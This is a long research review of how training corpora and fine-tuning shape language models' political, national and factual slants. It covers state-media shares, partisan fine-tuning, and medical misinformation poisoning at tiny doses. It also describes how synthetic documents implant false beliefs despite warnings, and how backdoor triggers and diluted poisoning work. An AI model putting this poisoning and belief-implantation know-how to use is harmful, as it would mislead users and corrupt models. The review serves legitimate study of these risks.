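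Among English state-media pages, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. That sounds like a flood of propaganda, but state media of both kinds made up only 0.36% of all English pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025. Multiplying the shares shows what happened:

| Share of all English pages | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled state media | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Independent state media | 0.22% | 0.01% |

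The presence of controlled outlets hardly grew, while the independent broadcasters almost disappeared. Li and colleagues trace part of the shift to 2016, when the number of controlled pages more than doubled. They attribute the sharp change since 2024 to publishers blocking crawlers.

The percentages depend on which year's ratings are used. The team applied the 2025 ratings to every earlier year. The US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, moved from independent to controlled in 2025, so its articles from 2013 also count as controlled. With the 2022 ratings, the rise is from 33% to 82%. The label also doesn't measure accuracy or identify which government is in control. Xinhua and the American-funded Radio Free Asia are both "controlled", although they give opposing accounts of China.

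State media makes up a much larger share of pages in languages with little other text online. It supplies 17.8% of the Uyghur pages, 8.3% of the Turkmen and 7.8% of the Belarusian, compared with 1.0% of the Russian and 0.2% of the Chinese. Controlled outlets publish 58.5% of the Uyghur state-media pages, or about a tenth of all Uyghur pages in the corpus. These figures count only pages from the outlets' own websites. Other researchers have also found text coordinated by the Chinese state in CulturaX, another multilingual corpus.

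Even in English, one side of a conflict can publish far more than the other. Li and colleagues compared 215,984 English articles from state-controlled Russian outlets with only 4,066 from Ukrainian ones. The Russian articles say Crimea "rejoined" Russia, while the Ukrainian ones say Russia "annexed" it. Private newspapers and Wikipedia also write about Crimea, so a model's training data as a whole is less lopsided than this, but the model has many more matching articles to draw on when a question uses the vocabulary of Russian state media.

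The team also tested retrieval from state media. They asked four models from 2024 which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, using 720 questions in English and in the languages of the countries that claim the territories. The models answered with no sources, with Wikipedia articles, or with state media. The team measured accuracy by agreement with Wikipedia.

Reading Wikipedia improved accuracy in seven of eight settings, while reading state media reduced it in eight of 16, raised it in two and made little difference in the other six. Answers differed most between languages when the model read only the English-language state media of the country whose language the question was in. For two of the models, agreement with Wikipedia in that setting differed by more than 100% between the language of the country in control and the languages of its rivals. Giving the model articles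 from all the claimants made its answers more consistent across languages but reduced their agreement with Wikipedia.

A test that scores answers against Wikipedia will favour answers written from Wikipedia, so the accuracy results are less persuasive than the differences between languages. Those differences show that models can repeat claims from the pages they retrieve, which is an effect of retrieval and not of the training corpus.

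### Comparing a corpus with the answers of its model

To connect training data with answers, researchers have to measure the same thing in both. Dodge and colleagues did this for ethnicity. They put 294,000 questions to a question-answering version of T5. In each, the model had to pick which of two people of different ethnicities had some good or bad quality, such as being a bad driver, and nothing in the question indicated the answer. Of 15 ethnicities, the model's answers were among the most favourable for "Jewish" and among the least favourable for "Arab".

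The researchers then counted words with a positive or negative tone in C4 paragraphs that mentioned either group. Of these words, 73.2% were positive near "Jewish" and 65.7% near "Arab". The gap was smaller in articles from *The New York Times* and absent in those from Al Jazeera. The gap in C4 runs in the same direction as in the model's answers, but with only one pair of groups, that would happen half the time by chance. Dodge and colleagues say they did not show a causal link.

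*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2025) made a broader comparison using 32 US Supreme Court cases, on subjects such as abortion, voting rights and the death penalty. An earlier survey had asked at least 1,500 Americans about each case. Xu and colleagues put the same questions to eight models, 30 times each, and recorded how often each model's answers agreed with the court. To measure the opinions in the training data, they searched five public corpora for keywords from each case. For a case on lethal injection, for example, the search returned 206 documents from Dolma, the corpus used to train the Allen Institute's early OLMo models. They then used Meta's Llama 3 70B to rate each document from strongly against the court's decision to strongly in favour.

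The results for Dolma had correlations of 0.63 and 0.57 with those for the two OLMo models. A correlation of +1 means two series of numbers rise and fall exactly together, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means they move in opposite directions. Both OLMo models matched the corpus significantly better than they matched Democrats or Republicans in the survey.

A general left-wing lean does not easily explain this result, because a model with such a lean should also have matched the Democrats. But only the OLMo models were trained on the exact corpus that the researchers searched. GPT-4o's answers also correlated with Dolma, although its training data are secret, while those of the multilingual model BLOOMZ correlated with none of the corpora that stood in for its training data. A correlation with Dolma is therefore weak evidence that Dolma in particular shaped a model's answers.

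Keyword searches also find only documents about the chosen cases. A 2026 study by You and colleagues similarly searched C4 for political content using keywords on narrow topics. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) instead drew random samples, which can show how common political text is in a whole corpus. They took about 500,000 documents from Dolma 3, the main corpus of Olmo 3, and about 200,000 from each of several others, leaving out collections of code and mathematics. After removing non-English text, they used two language models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, to label each document as left, right or neutral. If one model chose neutral and the other chose left or right, the document was labelled left or right accordingly. If one chose left and the other right, they used Gemma's label.

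| Training data | Used for | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio | Correlation with the model's views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, pre-training | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, end of base training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2, pre-training | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pre-training | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 0.66 |
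| Example answers | Olmo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 | 0.96 |
| Pairs of better and worse answers | Olmo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 | 0.93 |

Around 95% of the text is politically neutral by this measure, and left-wing documents outnumber right-wing ones in every collection. The post-training data contain less political text, but that text is more one-sided. The researchers compare the data with an even split between left and right, but do not argue that developers should aim for one.

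Errors in the labels push the ratios in different directions. On 2,923 news articles that people had labelled, the two models together correctly classified 75% of the right-wing articles but only 59% of the left-wing ones, mostly because they labelled left-wing articles as neutral. Correcting for this difference alone would raise Dolma 3's ratio from 1.77 to about 2.25.

Neutral documents mislabelled as left or right are harder to correct for. Neutral articles made up 39% of the test but make up about 94% of Dolma 3. If the models mislabelled 2% of Dolma 3's neutral documents in this way, those errors would account for nearly a third of all the documents they labelled left or right. The effect on the ratio would depend on how the errors were split between the two sides.

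Ceron and colleagues ran a second check, which was meant not to depend on the labels. Among documents from 94 well-known American news outlets, between 80% and 86% came from left-leaning outlets. But the check covered only documents that the models had already labelled left or right. Also, 74 of the 94 outlets (79%) are left-leaning, so the result would be similar if every outlet contributed the same number of documents. The left-wing skew is probably real, because it appears in corpora with separate origins, but its size is uncertain.

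### What a correlation over eight issues can show

The last column of the table comes from a separate comparison on eight policy issues: environmental protection, welfare, a liberal society, an open foreign policy, free-market economics, law and order, limits on migration, and restraint in public spending. GPT-5.4 mini judged whether documents supported or opposed each policy. A corpus's score is the number of supporting documents minus the number of opposing ones, divided by their total. RefinedWeb, for example, had 839 documents in favour of more environmental protection and 217 against, which gives (839 − 217)/1,056 = 0.59.

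To score the models on the same scale, the team used 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, such as a proposal for free childcare three days a week. They gave each model 72 versions of each statement, with different wordings and instructions, and collected 30 answers to each version. Scores could range from −1, for a model that always opposed a policy, to 1, for one that always agreed with it.

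The correlation between corpus and model averaged 0.88 across seven pairings. Five of these involve versions of Olmo 3, so the average is much weaker evidence than seven independent results would be. Each correlation is also imprecise because it is based on only eight issues. The 95% confidence interval for Falcon2 runs from 0.46 to 0.98. For Pythia, which often gave no valid answer, it runs from −0.09 to 0.93, so the data are compatible with no relationship.

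A correlation also doesn't measure how strong the views are. If a corpus scored 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on three issues and its model scored 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, the correlation would be a perfect 1, although the model would be three times as one-sided. A high correlation therefore doesn't show that a model reproduces the proportions of its corpus.

The wording of the issues causes a more serious problem. Support is the left-wing position on four of them and the right-wing position on the other four. Since the corpora lean left on all eight, their scores form one positive cluster and one negative cluster, and any left-leaning model will produce the same two clusters. Based on RefinedWeb's counts, a model that leaned left by the same amount on every issue, whatever its corpus contained, would have a correlation of about 0.91 with RefinedWeb, slightly higher than the real figure for Falcon2. So the correlation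 mainly reflects that both the corpus and the model lean left, and it is little evidence of whether the model leans further left on the issues where its corpus does.

The method also cannot show which corpus a model learned from. RefinedWeb and the Pile correlate at 0.997 over the eight issues. Falcon2 correlates with RefinedWeb at 0.88, so it must correlate with the Pile at 0.84 or more, although it was not trained on the Pile. The similarity of the corpora could explain why models from different developers express similar views.

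Comparing the stages of training is more useful. Olmo 3's base model already leaned the same way as the finished assistant on every issue, which suggests that the slant predates post-training. However, base models follow instructions poorly, so their answers are weak and inconsistent, and Olmo 3 was the only model whose data Ceron and colleagues could examine at every stage. They stress that a correlation cannot show what would happen if a developer changed the data.

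### When a language model labels the slant

Both political studies used language models to label the documents, which creates a risk of circular evidence. Suppose models tend to oppose limits on migration, and also tend to label neutral reports about a border as opposing those limits. The labelling model would then score the corpus as opposed to limits, matching the answers of the model under test, even if the corpus had no such slant.

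Two studies found bias in how language models label political text. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) used language models to repeat an experiment in which people had judged whether political statements were positive, negative or neutral, with or without the name of a party. Naming the party changed people's judgments only when the party was extreme, but it changed the models' judgments for centre-left and centre-right parties too. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) reports that models gave more positive labels to text about politicians with left-wing, libertarian positions and more negative labels to text about right-wing, authoritarian ones. In English, the larger model had the stronger bias.

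Using a model to label documents is a bigger weakness in Xu and colleagues' study than in the other, because Llama 3 70B did the labelling and was also one of the eight models tested. The OLMo models were labelled against by a different model, but similarities in how the models interpret text could still raise the correlation, and could also explain why the OLMo models matched the corpus better than they matched people. The researchers checked Llama's ratings by labelling 80 documents themselves, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.68. That correlation leaves plenty of room for error, and 80 documents spread over 32 cases are too few to show whether the errors favour one side.

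Ceron and colleagues did not use any of the models under test as labellers, and they checked the labels against two people's readings of 200 documents. The two readers agreed well on environmental protection, scoring 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, but only moderately on public spending, at 0.48. One reader, who was also an author of the study, settled the disagreements. Of the documents that GPT-5.4 mini labelled as taking a position on law and order, 31% did not take that position according to the readers.

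A stronger check would be to have people from both political camps label a random sample of the corpus, with the names of parties and politicians hidden, and to count the errors on left-wing and right-wing documents separately. Ceron and colleagues did count errors separately, and found that their labels miss more of the left-wing text.

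## Experiments that change the training data and measure the answers

Correlations such as those for Olmo 3 do not show whether the corpus caused the slant in the answers. To find out, researchers have to change the training text themselves. They train identical copies of a model in the same way on texts that differ in one respect, then ask every copy the same questions. If the answers differ by more than they do between repeated runs of the same training, the text caused the difference.

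The ideal experiment would train a large model from scratch twice, on different data, but almost no research group can afford this. Some teams therefore train small models from scratch. They control all the training documents, but these models learn few facts, write poorly and usually receive no post-training, so their mistakes may not resemble a chatbot's. Other teams use continued pre-training, in which they train an existing model further on added documents. This works with larger models, but the added text comes last and all together, whereas in a real corpus the same pages would be scattered among billions of others.

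Training on text concentrated on one topic can overstate its effect. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a model on false reports about a drug for the nerve disease ALS, and the model then brought up the drug when someone asked about careers in healthcare policy. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary web text made this less common. Continued pre-training can also understate the effect, because a short course of extra text has to overcome everything the model learned before. These experiments are therefore good evidence that a skew passes from text to answers, but a poor guide to how far it would move a commercial chatbot.

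### Adding partisan text

In an early experiment on political text, *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) assembled six collections of similar size. Three held left-wing, centrist and right-wing news, and three held Reddit posts in the same categories. The news labels came from AllSides, which rates the political lean of outlets, and the "centrist" Reddit posts came from communities that don't discuss politics. The team removed posts that a classifier rated as hateful, so that any effect would come from ordinary partisan writing. They then continued training two models that were already old, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on each collection.

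The team measured the result with the political compass test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements that gives a social score from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative) and an economic score from −10 (left) to 10 (right). RoBERTa fills gaps in sentences rather than writing replies, so the team followed each statement with "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "disagree". GPT-2 wrote replies, and another program judged whether each reply agreed with the statement.

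The models generally moved towards the politics of the added text. RoBERTa moved furthest after training on left-wing Reddit posts, which changed its social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Most shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and its economic score by 0.90, while news moved them by 0.64 and 0.61. Larger collections and longer training did not push the model to the extremes. Text from after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017 usually left the models further from the centre than earlier text did, which suggests that they picked up growing polarisation in the sources.

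The questionnaire is a weak measure. Feng and colleagues list complaints that its scoring is unclear, its statements are vague and it has a libertarian bias. RoBERTa's score also depends on a few words, so training it on text in which people often write "I agree" might change the score even if the politics of the text were no different.

Their second experiment avoids the questionnaire. They trained RoBERTa and four of its partisan versions to detect hate speech and misinformation, using the same labelled examples for all of them. The original RoBERTa scored 88.8 out of 100 on misinformation. The partisan versions scored as follows:

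| Text added to RoBERTa | Misinformation | Hate speech against Black people | Hate speech against white people | Hate speech against men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing news | 88.6 | 89.9 | 86.2 | 85.6 |
| Left-wing Reddit | 87.8 | 89.8 | 85.1 | 86.2 |
| Right-wing news | 86.5 | 88.8 | 86.4 | 86.9 |
| Right-wing Reddit | 86.0 | 88.0 | 86.9 | 83.7 |

The left-leaning versions were better at spotting hatred of Black people, and the right-leaning ones at spotting hatred of white people. Feng and colleagues say that the right-leaning versions were also better at spotting hatred of men, but the version trained on right-wing Reddit did worst of the four at this. The gaps are only one to three points, so the results for any single group are suggestive at best.

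The results for misinformation were similar, with each side's models more likely to accept false claims from its own media. Both right-leaning versions accepted a false claim by Trump that crime was at record levels, and both left-leaning versions accepted a false claim by Senator Bernie Sanders about water prices in Flint. The original model rejected both. The added text therefore still influenced the models after they had trained on more than 20,000 labelled examples of true and false claims.

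Left-wing and right-wing posts differ in subject and tone as well as politics, and any of these differences could have changed the scores. The same problem arises whenever researchers add existing text unchanged to the training data, including in later experiments by others with Chinese state news.

Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, avoided this problem by having a language model write every document in four versions. All four described the same people using a chatbot for the same task, in the same kind of article, and differed only in the people's motive: helping others, exploiting others, pursuing legitimate goals of their own, or simply finishing the task. They trained copies of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on about 12,000 documents of each version.

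The copy trained on text about exploitative users attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other models. The models also played a game in which a player can send up to $10 to a partner, who receives triple the amount and may return some of it. When the partner had a long record of returning little, this copy sent 8 cents to a person but $7.19 to a random device with the same record, so its distrust was aimed at people and was not just caution about losing money.

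This comes close to directly demonstrating social bias in the sense used here, since a description of a group changed how the model treated its members. Most of the main results also appeared in a second model, from the Olmo family, although some of the game results did not. Comparing the matched copies with each other is more reliable than comparing them with the original model, because the extra training evidently had effects unrelated to its message. For example, when a partner had no record, even the copy trained on exploitation sent more money than the original Qwen did.

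### Adding slanted example answers

Training on slanted example answers can shift a model's answers with far less text. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, collected about 6,000 questions on six subjects: crime and guns, the economy, gender and sexuality, immigration, race, and science. GPT-4 wrote a left-wing and a right-wing answer to each, without naming parties or ideologies. The team trained Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 on about 1,000 one-sided answers about a single subject, then tested the models on all six. The scale ran from −1, for a model that always gave left-wing answers, to 1, for one that always gave right-wing answers.

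Both models started left of zero on most subjects and moved in the direction of their training. After right-wing training, some of GPT-3.5's scores moved by nearly 2, the full length of the scale. The slant also spread to other subjects. For example, training on right-wing answers about race made GPT-3.5 strongly right-wing on science, even though the team had removed training questions that touched on other subjects. A hundred slanted examples were enough to cause a clear shift, and so was a training set in which only 2% of the examples were slanted.

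GPT-4 both wrote the training answers and scored the results, so the models might have learned phrases that GPT-4 associates with one side. GPT-4's scores largely agreed with those of three people and two other models, and the team also used the political compass test.

The 2% figure is realistic, since Ceron and colleagues found that left-wing answers make up a similar share of Olmo 3's example answers. Chen and colleagues' examples directly answered opinion questions, but most of the left-wing answers in Olmo 3's data do not, so the same share would presumably have a weaker effect. Still, a developer who looks for political bias only in the web corpus could miss a more influential source, because example answers show a model how to answer, while a partisan web page shows it only what some people write.

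### False medical articles in a training corpus

When an experiment tests factual claims, researchers can count how many answers become wrong. The best-known example is Alber, Yang and colleagues' *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025). Data poisoning means planting text in a corpus to change what a model does. The team simulated it in private copies of the Pile, a public corpus of web pages, books, code and medical papers.

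The researchers chose 60 topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. According to the technology site TechSpot, these topics appear in about 4.5% of the Pile's documents. Common subjects such as depression, stroke and blood pressure appear most often, and specific drug names are among the rarest. In each field, the researchers replaced ordinary training text with false articles about some topics and left the others unaltered as controls.

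According to the paper's supplement, Alber and colleagues trained seven models from scratch. Each had 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and was trained on 31.4 billion tokens. One was trained on the normal corpus. For the other six, false articles about one of the three fields made up 0.5% or 1% of all the training text, so each false article appeared about five or ten times during training. A real corpus would contain fewer exact repeats, because developers delete copies.

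The team then lowered the share of false text in the training data, using false articles about vaccines. At the lowest share, 0.001%, a model with 4 billion parameters learned from about 100 billion tokens, of which one million were false. Harmful content rose by 4.8%, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*. This presumably means percentage points, since reviewers could not have detected so small a relative rise in the hundreds of passages they read. TechSpot reports that over 7% of answers were wrong at the same share of false text, but that figure is the total, not the increase.

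The models were base models, so each received a few opening words, such as the name of a disease followed by "treatment", and continued the text. Physicians read passages from the altered and normal models and marked those that could hurt a patient who believed them. This review is slower than automatic scoring, but it catches dangerous advice in any wording.

For vaccines, five of the ten openings were about risks, dangers, side effects or what the vaccine "may cause". Such wording resembles anti-vaccine articles more than medical papers, so the rise might well have been smaller for neutral questions. The statistical evidence at the lowest dose is also weak. Carew, in a summary for clinicians, gives a P value of 0.038, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in about one in 26 such tests. Tangermann's headline, that this dose compromises "the whole thing", considerably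 exaggerates a rise of about five points.

At the higher doses, 0.5% and 1%, the models produced more harmful text about the altered topics and also about medical subjects that the false articles didn't cover. Post-training might have reduced this, but the team's attempts to correct the models did not help significantly. They told the 0.001% model to follow the best medical evidence, gave it relevant research abstracts, and trained a more heavily altered model on 16,407 medical questions and answers. They note that models with ordinary post-training might make better use of such help.

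The altered models scored about as well as the normal ones on standard benchmarks, including multiple-choice questions from medical examinations, questions about research abstracts, and general tests in which a model completes a passage. A medical examination covers thousands of subjects, so a model can repeat falsehoods about ten of them and lose few marks. Because the models were so small, they probably did little better than guessing on the hardest examinations, so their scores had little room to fall. Choosing among four or five answers is also a different task from writing advice, in which a model can include a falsehood that nobody asked about.

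Alber and colleagues also built a screen that checks text after a model writes it. GPT-4 breaks each passage into simple claims of the form "drug, may treat, disease". A program then looks for each claim's closest match in a knowledge graph, here a database of 416,302 medical relationships drawn from research papers. The screen flags any claim that the database does not contain.

The screen caught 91.9% of harmful passages, 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful, and its overall accuracy was 78.1%. These figures imply that about 71% of the test passages were harmful and that the screen also flagged about 56% of the harmless ones. If only one passage in ten were harmful, as might be more typical in use, the screen would flag about 60 of every 100 passages, of which only nine would be harmful. It would be useful for choosing which passages a doctor should check, but it would block far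 too much good advice if it ran on its own.

### True and false statements in competition

The Pile experiment varied the amount of false text in a whole corpus, but not the share of text about a particular fact that was false. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) varied that share in *Layer of Truth*. They chose 52 well-established facts and gave each a plausible false version, such as that the tiger is the fastest animal or that Marseille is the capital of France. They then wrote many statements of both versions in the style of news, encyclopedias, forums, social media and academic papers.

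Four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, continued their training on nothing but these statements. The share of false answers rose steeply with the share of false statements:

| Share of statements that were false | Share of answers that were false |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | above 55%, up to about 64% |

A further 25–35% of answers matched neither version, whatever share of the added statements was false. Among the remaining answers, the false version made up roughly 10% when 10% of the statements were false, and a little over 40% when half were. These figures are close to what would be expected from the theory of next-word prediction. The models sometimes gave the correct answer even when every added statement was false, presumably because they had learned it in their original training.

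The change was also often sudden, coming after long stretches of training in which the model kept its original preference. When all the statements were false, a visible shift came after only about 100,000 tokens of statements about 52 facts, which is roughly the length of a novel.

Choosing the wrong capital is a shallow test, because a model could repeat a sentence from its training without using the claim in other tasks. Slocum and colleagues tested whether models "believe" a false claim, meaning that they use it in related tasks, keep to it when challenged, and represent it internally much as they represent a true statement. For each of 24 false claims, they further trained Llama 3.3 70B, which had already had post-training, on documents that treated the claim as true. One claim was that bakers usually set the oven to 450°F for cakes, when the normal temperature is about 350°F.

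The trained model used 450°F when writing recipes and oven software, and its answers about safety rules in commercial kitchens accounted for the extra heat. For most claims, its answer also stayed the same through four rounds of counterarguments from another model. Longer reasoning made little difference. In one case, a reasoning model wrote that 350°F was common advice and still answered 450°F.

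How well a false claim took hold depended heavily on its plausibility. False accounts of recent events and subtle technical errors took hold well, but claims that contradicted basic science, such as a new law of gravity, held up poorly. The model trained on the false law used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

The team then put a warning at the top of every document, saying that the document was synthetic and was meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version listed the false parts. The warnings weakened the model's belief only in the most implausible claims. For the others, training had much the same effect as before, even though the model easily recognised the warnings when asked whether the documents were trustworthy. The only training text that produced none of the false beliefs consisted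 of conversations in which the model was told to pretend that the claim was true.

This result raises concern about posts that a social network has marked as false but left online, since a crawler would collect the label together with the claim. It applies less to fact-checks, because the labelled documents gave one warning and then argued for the claim to the end, whereas a Full Fact article on coughing and heart attacks explains throughout why the advice is wrong.

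The apparent authority of a document made little difference either. Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to cite real institutions, invented ones or none, and the models' answers agreed with the false claims about as much each time. Replacing technical terms with everyday language reduced this agreement slightly. In tests of models from 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger models' answers agreed with the false claims at least as much as the smaller models' did.

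### How much false text is enough

Alber and colleagues found a measurable effect when 0.001% of the training text was false, while Churina and colleagues found few false answers even at 10%. These percentages can't be compared directly, because the first is a share of all the training text, most of which has nothing to do with vaccines, and the second is a share of only the statements about one fact.

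Suppose a corpus contains 100 billion tokens, and one million of them support a false medical claim. The false text is 0.001% of the corpus whatever the claim is about. Its share of the text that bears on the claim depends on how much true text there is:

| How widely people write about the claim | True tokens | False tokens | False share of the corpus | False share of text on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
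| Very widely | 99 million | 1 million | 0.001% | 1% |
| Occasionally | 1 million | 1 million | 0.001% | 50% |
| Hardly at all | 111,000 | 1 million | 0.001% | 90% |

If Churina and colleagues' results carried over, the same million tokens would have almost no effect in the first case, but would produce false answers about 30% of the time in the second and more than half the time in the third. Reaching 50% on the widely discussed claim would take 99 million tokens of false text, or about 0.1% of the corpus. A rare topic needs less false text because the corpus contains fewer true statements about it.

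The higher doses in the Pile look much larger when measured this way. If 60 topics appear in 4.5% of the documents, an average topic appears in about 0.075% of them, or somewhat more if many documents mention several topics. A 0.5% dose spread over ten altered topics comes to 0.05% of the training text for each. For an average topic, the false text may therefore have made up as much as 40% of the training text about it. This estimate is rough, because documents vary in length and many mention a disease only in passing, but the false share was clearly well above 0.5%.

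This does not fully explain the result at 0.001%. Vaccines are widely discussed, so one million false tokens should have been a small share of the text about them. The false text may have been a larger share of what follows the particular openings the team used, since far less text follows "vaccine dangers" than mentions vaccines. Chance may also have contributed. The general claim that a tiny amount of misinformation damages a whole model depends heavily on this one result, so repeating the experiment with neutral questions and more passages would be valuable.

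Evidence that rare topics are more vulnerable is mixed. Slocum and colleagues' results support the idea indirectly. False claims took hold more easily when the original model gave them a higher probability, and that probability was a good predictor of whether training would implant them. But Churina and colleagues found that common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones. Their added text had the same ratio of true to false statements for every fact, so rare facts did not face weaker competition there. Common facts may also have shifted more because the model started with a strong preference for the right answer, which left more room for a drop. None of these experiments settles the question, because none varied the number of true statements about a topic while holding the number of false ones constant.

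Absolute amounts are hard to compare as well. In Slocum and colleagues' tests, it usually took 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens, to instil a belief, and the least plausible claims needed the most. Five million tokens would be less than 0.0001% of Olmo 3's corpus. But the model in these tests was trained on the documents at the end of its training, mixed only with an equal amount of ordinary web text, so they would probably have less effect if they were spread through trillions of tokens that included corrections. The same limit applies to Kumar and colleagues' finding that descriptions of exploitative users changed a model's stated beliefs at 1% of the training tokens, because that was 1% of a short extra course of training.

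Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, trained Qwen3-8B on 40 false facts, using different numbers of documents per fact. They then placed a different false fact in the model's instructions and measured how often the model acted on it without mentioning where it came from. The score was 0.08 for the original model, 0.21 after training on one document per fact, 0.28 after 100 and 0.32 after 500. These figures therefore concern a general readiness to adopt whatever the input states, and do not show how many documents it takes to implant a falsehood.

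This tendency to act on new false facts grew much more with varied training than with repetition. In a larger test, where each document came after a statement of its false fact, models acted on new false facts in 65% of answers after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000, compared with 9% for the original model. The training was designed to produce this behaviour, so the results do not show that ordinary misinformation on the web makes models more likely to act on false facts.

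### Hidden triggers are a different problem

News reports about data poisoning often combine these results with research on hidden triggers, also called backdoors. A model with a hidden trigger behaves normally until a particular phrase appears in its input, then does something the attacker chose, such as producing nonsense. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) found that the number of documents needed to create a hidden trigger hardly grew as models and their training corpora became larger.

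That finding does not transfer to false beliefs. An attacker can invent a trigger phrase that appears nowhere else, so no other text teaches the model how to respond to it, however large the corpus is. But true statements about a vaccine work against a false claim about it, and a larger corpus usually contains more of these true statements. A false belief can also appear in the answer to an ordinary question, whereas only people who type the trigger phrase see its effect.

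Adding clean text to training data can reduce the harm from bad text or increase it. In Churina and colleagues' experiment, models gave fewer false answers when a larger share of the training statements were true. Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, found in small models that planted examples with little effect on their own could create a hidden trigger once the researchers added clean, contrasting examples. A plausible explanation is that the contrast teaches the model exactly when to produce the planted behaviour.

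## Whether national slant comes from web text or from later training

Researchers can slant a model by adding partisan or false text to its training data, but that does not show that web text slanted the models people use. Two papers from May 2026 reach opposing conclusions about the source of national slant, a tendency to favour one country or its government. One traces it to state media in the training corpus, and the other to post-training.

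### Six studies of state media

In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues argue from six linked studies that governments already influence commercial models through the text they put on the web. They began with writing known to have been shaped by the Chinese state: about 530,000 newspaper articles that an earlier project had traced to government scripts, and 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

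The team searched for copies of this writing in the Chinese part of the multilingual corpus CulturaX. A page counted as a match if enough of its five-word sequences also appeared in one of the articles. About 3.1 million of the 189 million pages (1.64%) matched. Among pages that named political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the name.

Two assistants read pairs of texts just above the threshold and judged that 86% and 95% involved copying. Most matching pages shared only some passages with an article, so a match does not mean that the whole page is propaganda. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or Chinese news sites, and the ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotech company and a machinery maker. A developer that excluded official outlets would therefore miss most of this text, as would a count of the outlets' own pages,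 such as the one by Li and colleagues.

Waight and colleagues also say that the matches outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to 1. That ratio compares copied text on any site with pages on Wikipedia's own site. When they searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio was about 12 to 1.

The second study looked for signs of the same writing in commercial models, whose training data are secret. The team picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases that distinguish the state's text from other Chinese web pages, and gave five GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3% and nearly 10% of the phrases almost exactly, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other pages. The state phrases had more possible endings than the ordinary ones, so predictable wording doesn't seem to explain the result. Some models also reproduced three-sentence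 passages from scripted articles, which is harder to attribute to widely repeated slogans.

To test cause and effect, the team continued the pre-training of Llama 2 13B, a Meta model that had seen very little Chinese. They trained separate copies on three collections:

- scripted newspaper articles
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
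- random Chinese pages from CulturaX that showed little or no overlap with the state's text

Each copy and the original model then received the same short post-training in English. The team asked them all 144 questions about China in Chinese, and GPT-4o judged whether each copy's answer was more favourable to China than the original model's. If training had changed nothing, GPT-4o would have picked the copy's answer about half the time. After only 6,400 scripted examples (at most 3.3 million tokens), it picked the copy's answer almost 80% of the time.

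The other two collections also made the answers more favourable, but by less. Part of the rise therefore came from training on Chinese text of any kind, and only the rest can be due to the scripts. It is uncertain whether the scripts caused even that, because the topic categories were as broad as "local politics" and the scripted articles may have contained more about the institutions in the questions.

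The win rate also does not measure how much an answer changed, but some changes were large. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on 64,000 random web pages both answered that it is. The copy trained on 64,000 scripted examples answered that China is a democracy. The effect also appeared in other languages, most strongly in Japanese and in Chinese written in traditional characters, which share many tokens with the training text. The team got similar results with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B.

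### From Chinese questions to 37 countries

If commercial models learned from the same material, they should answer questions about China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to 70 such questions. They saw both answers in the same language, so they did not know which was originally in Chinese. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time, compared with 52.8% for questions about other countries. When language models judged instead, the figure for China ranged from 69% for Claude 3 Sonnet to 88% for the larger Claude 3 Opus.

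Questions from real users gave the same result. The team used 822 prompts from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, all mentioning Xi or the Communist Party. In a sample of the ChatGPT conversations about Chinese politics, nearly half were requests to write something, such as a school essay, so people other than the user may also read the slanted wording. But conversations about Chinese politics made up only about 1.7% of those in Chinese.

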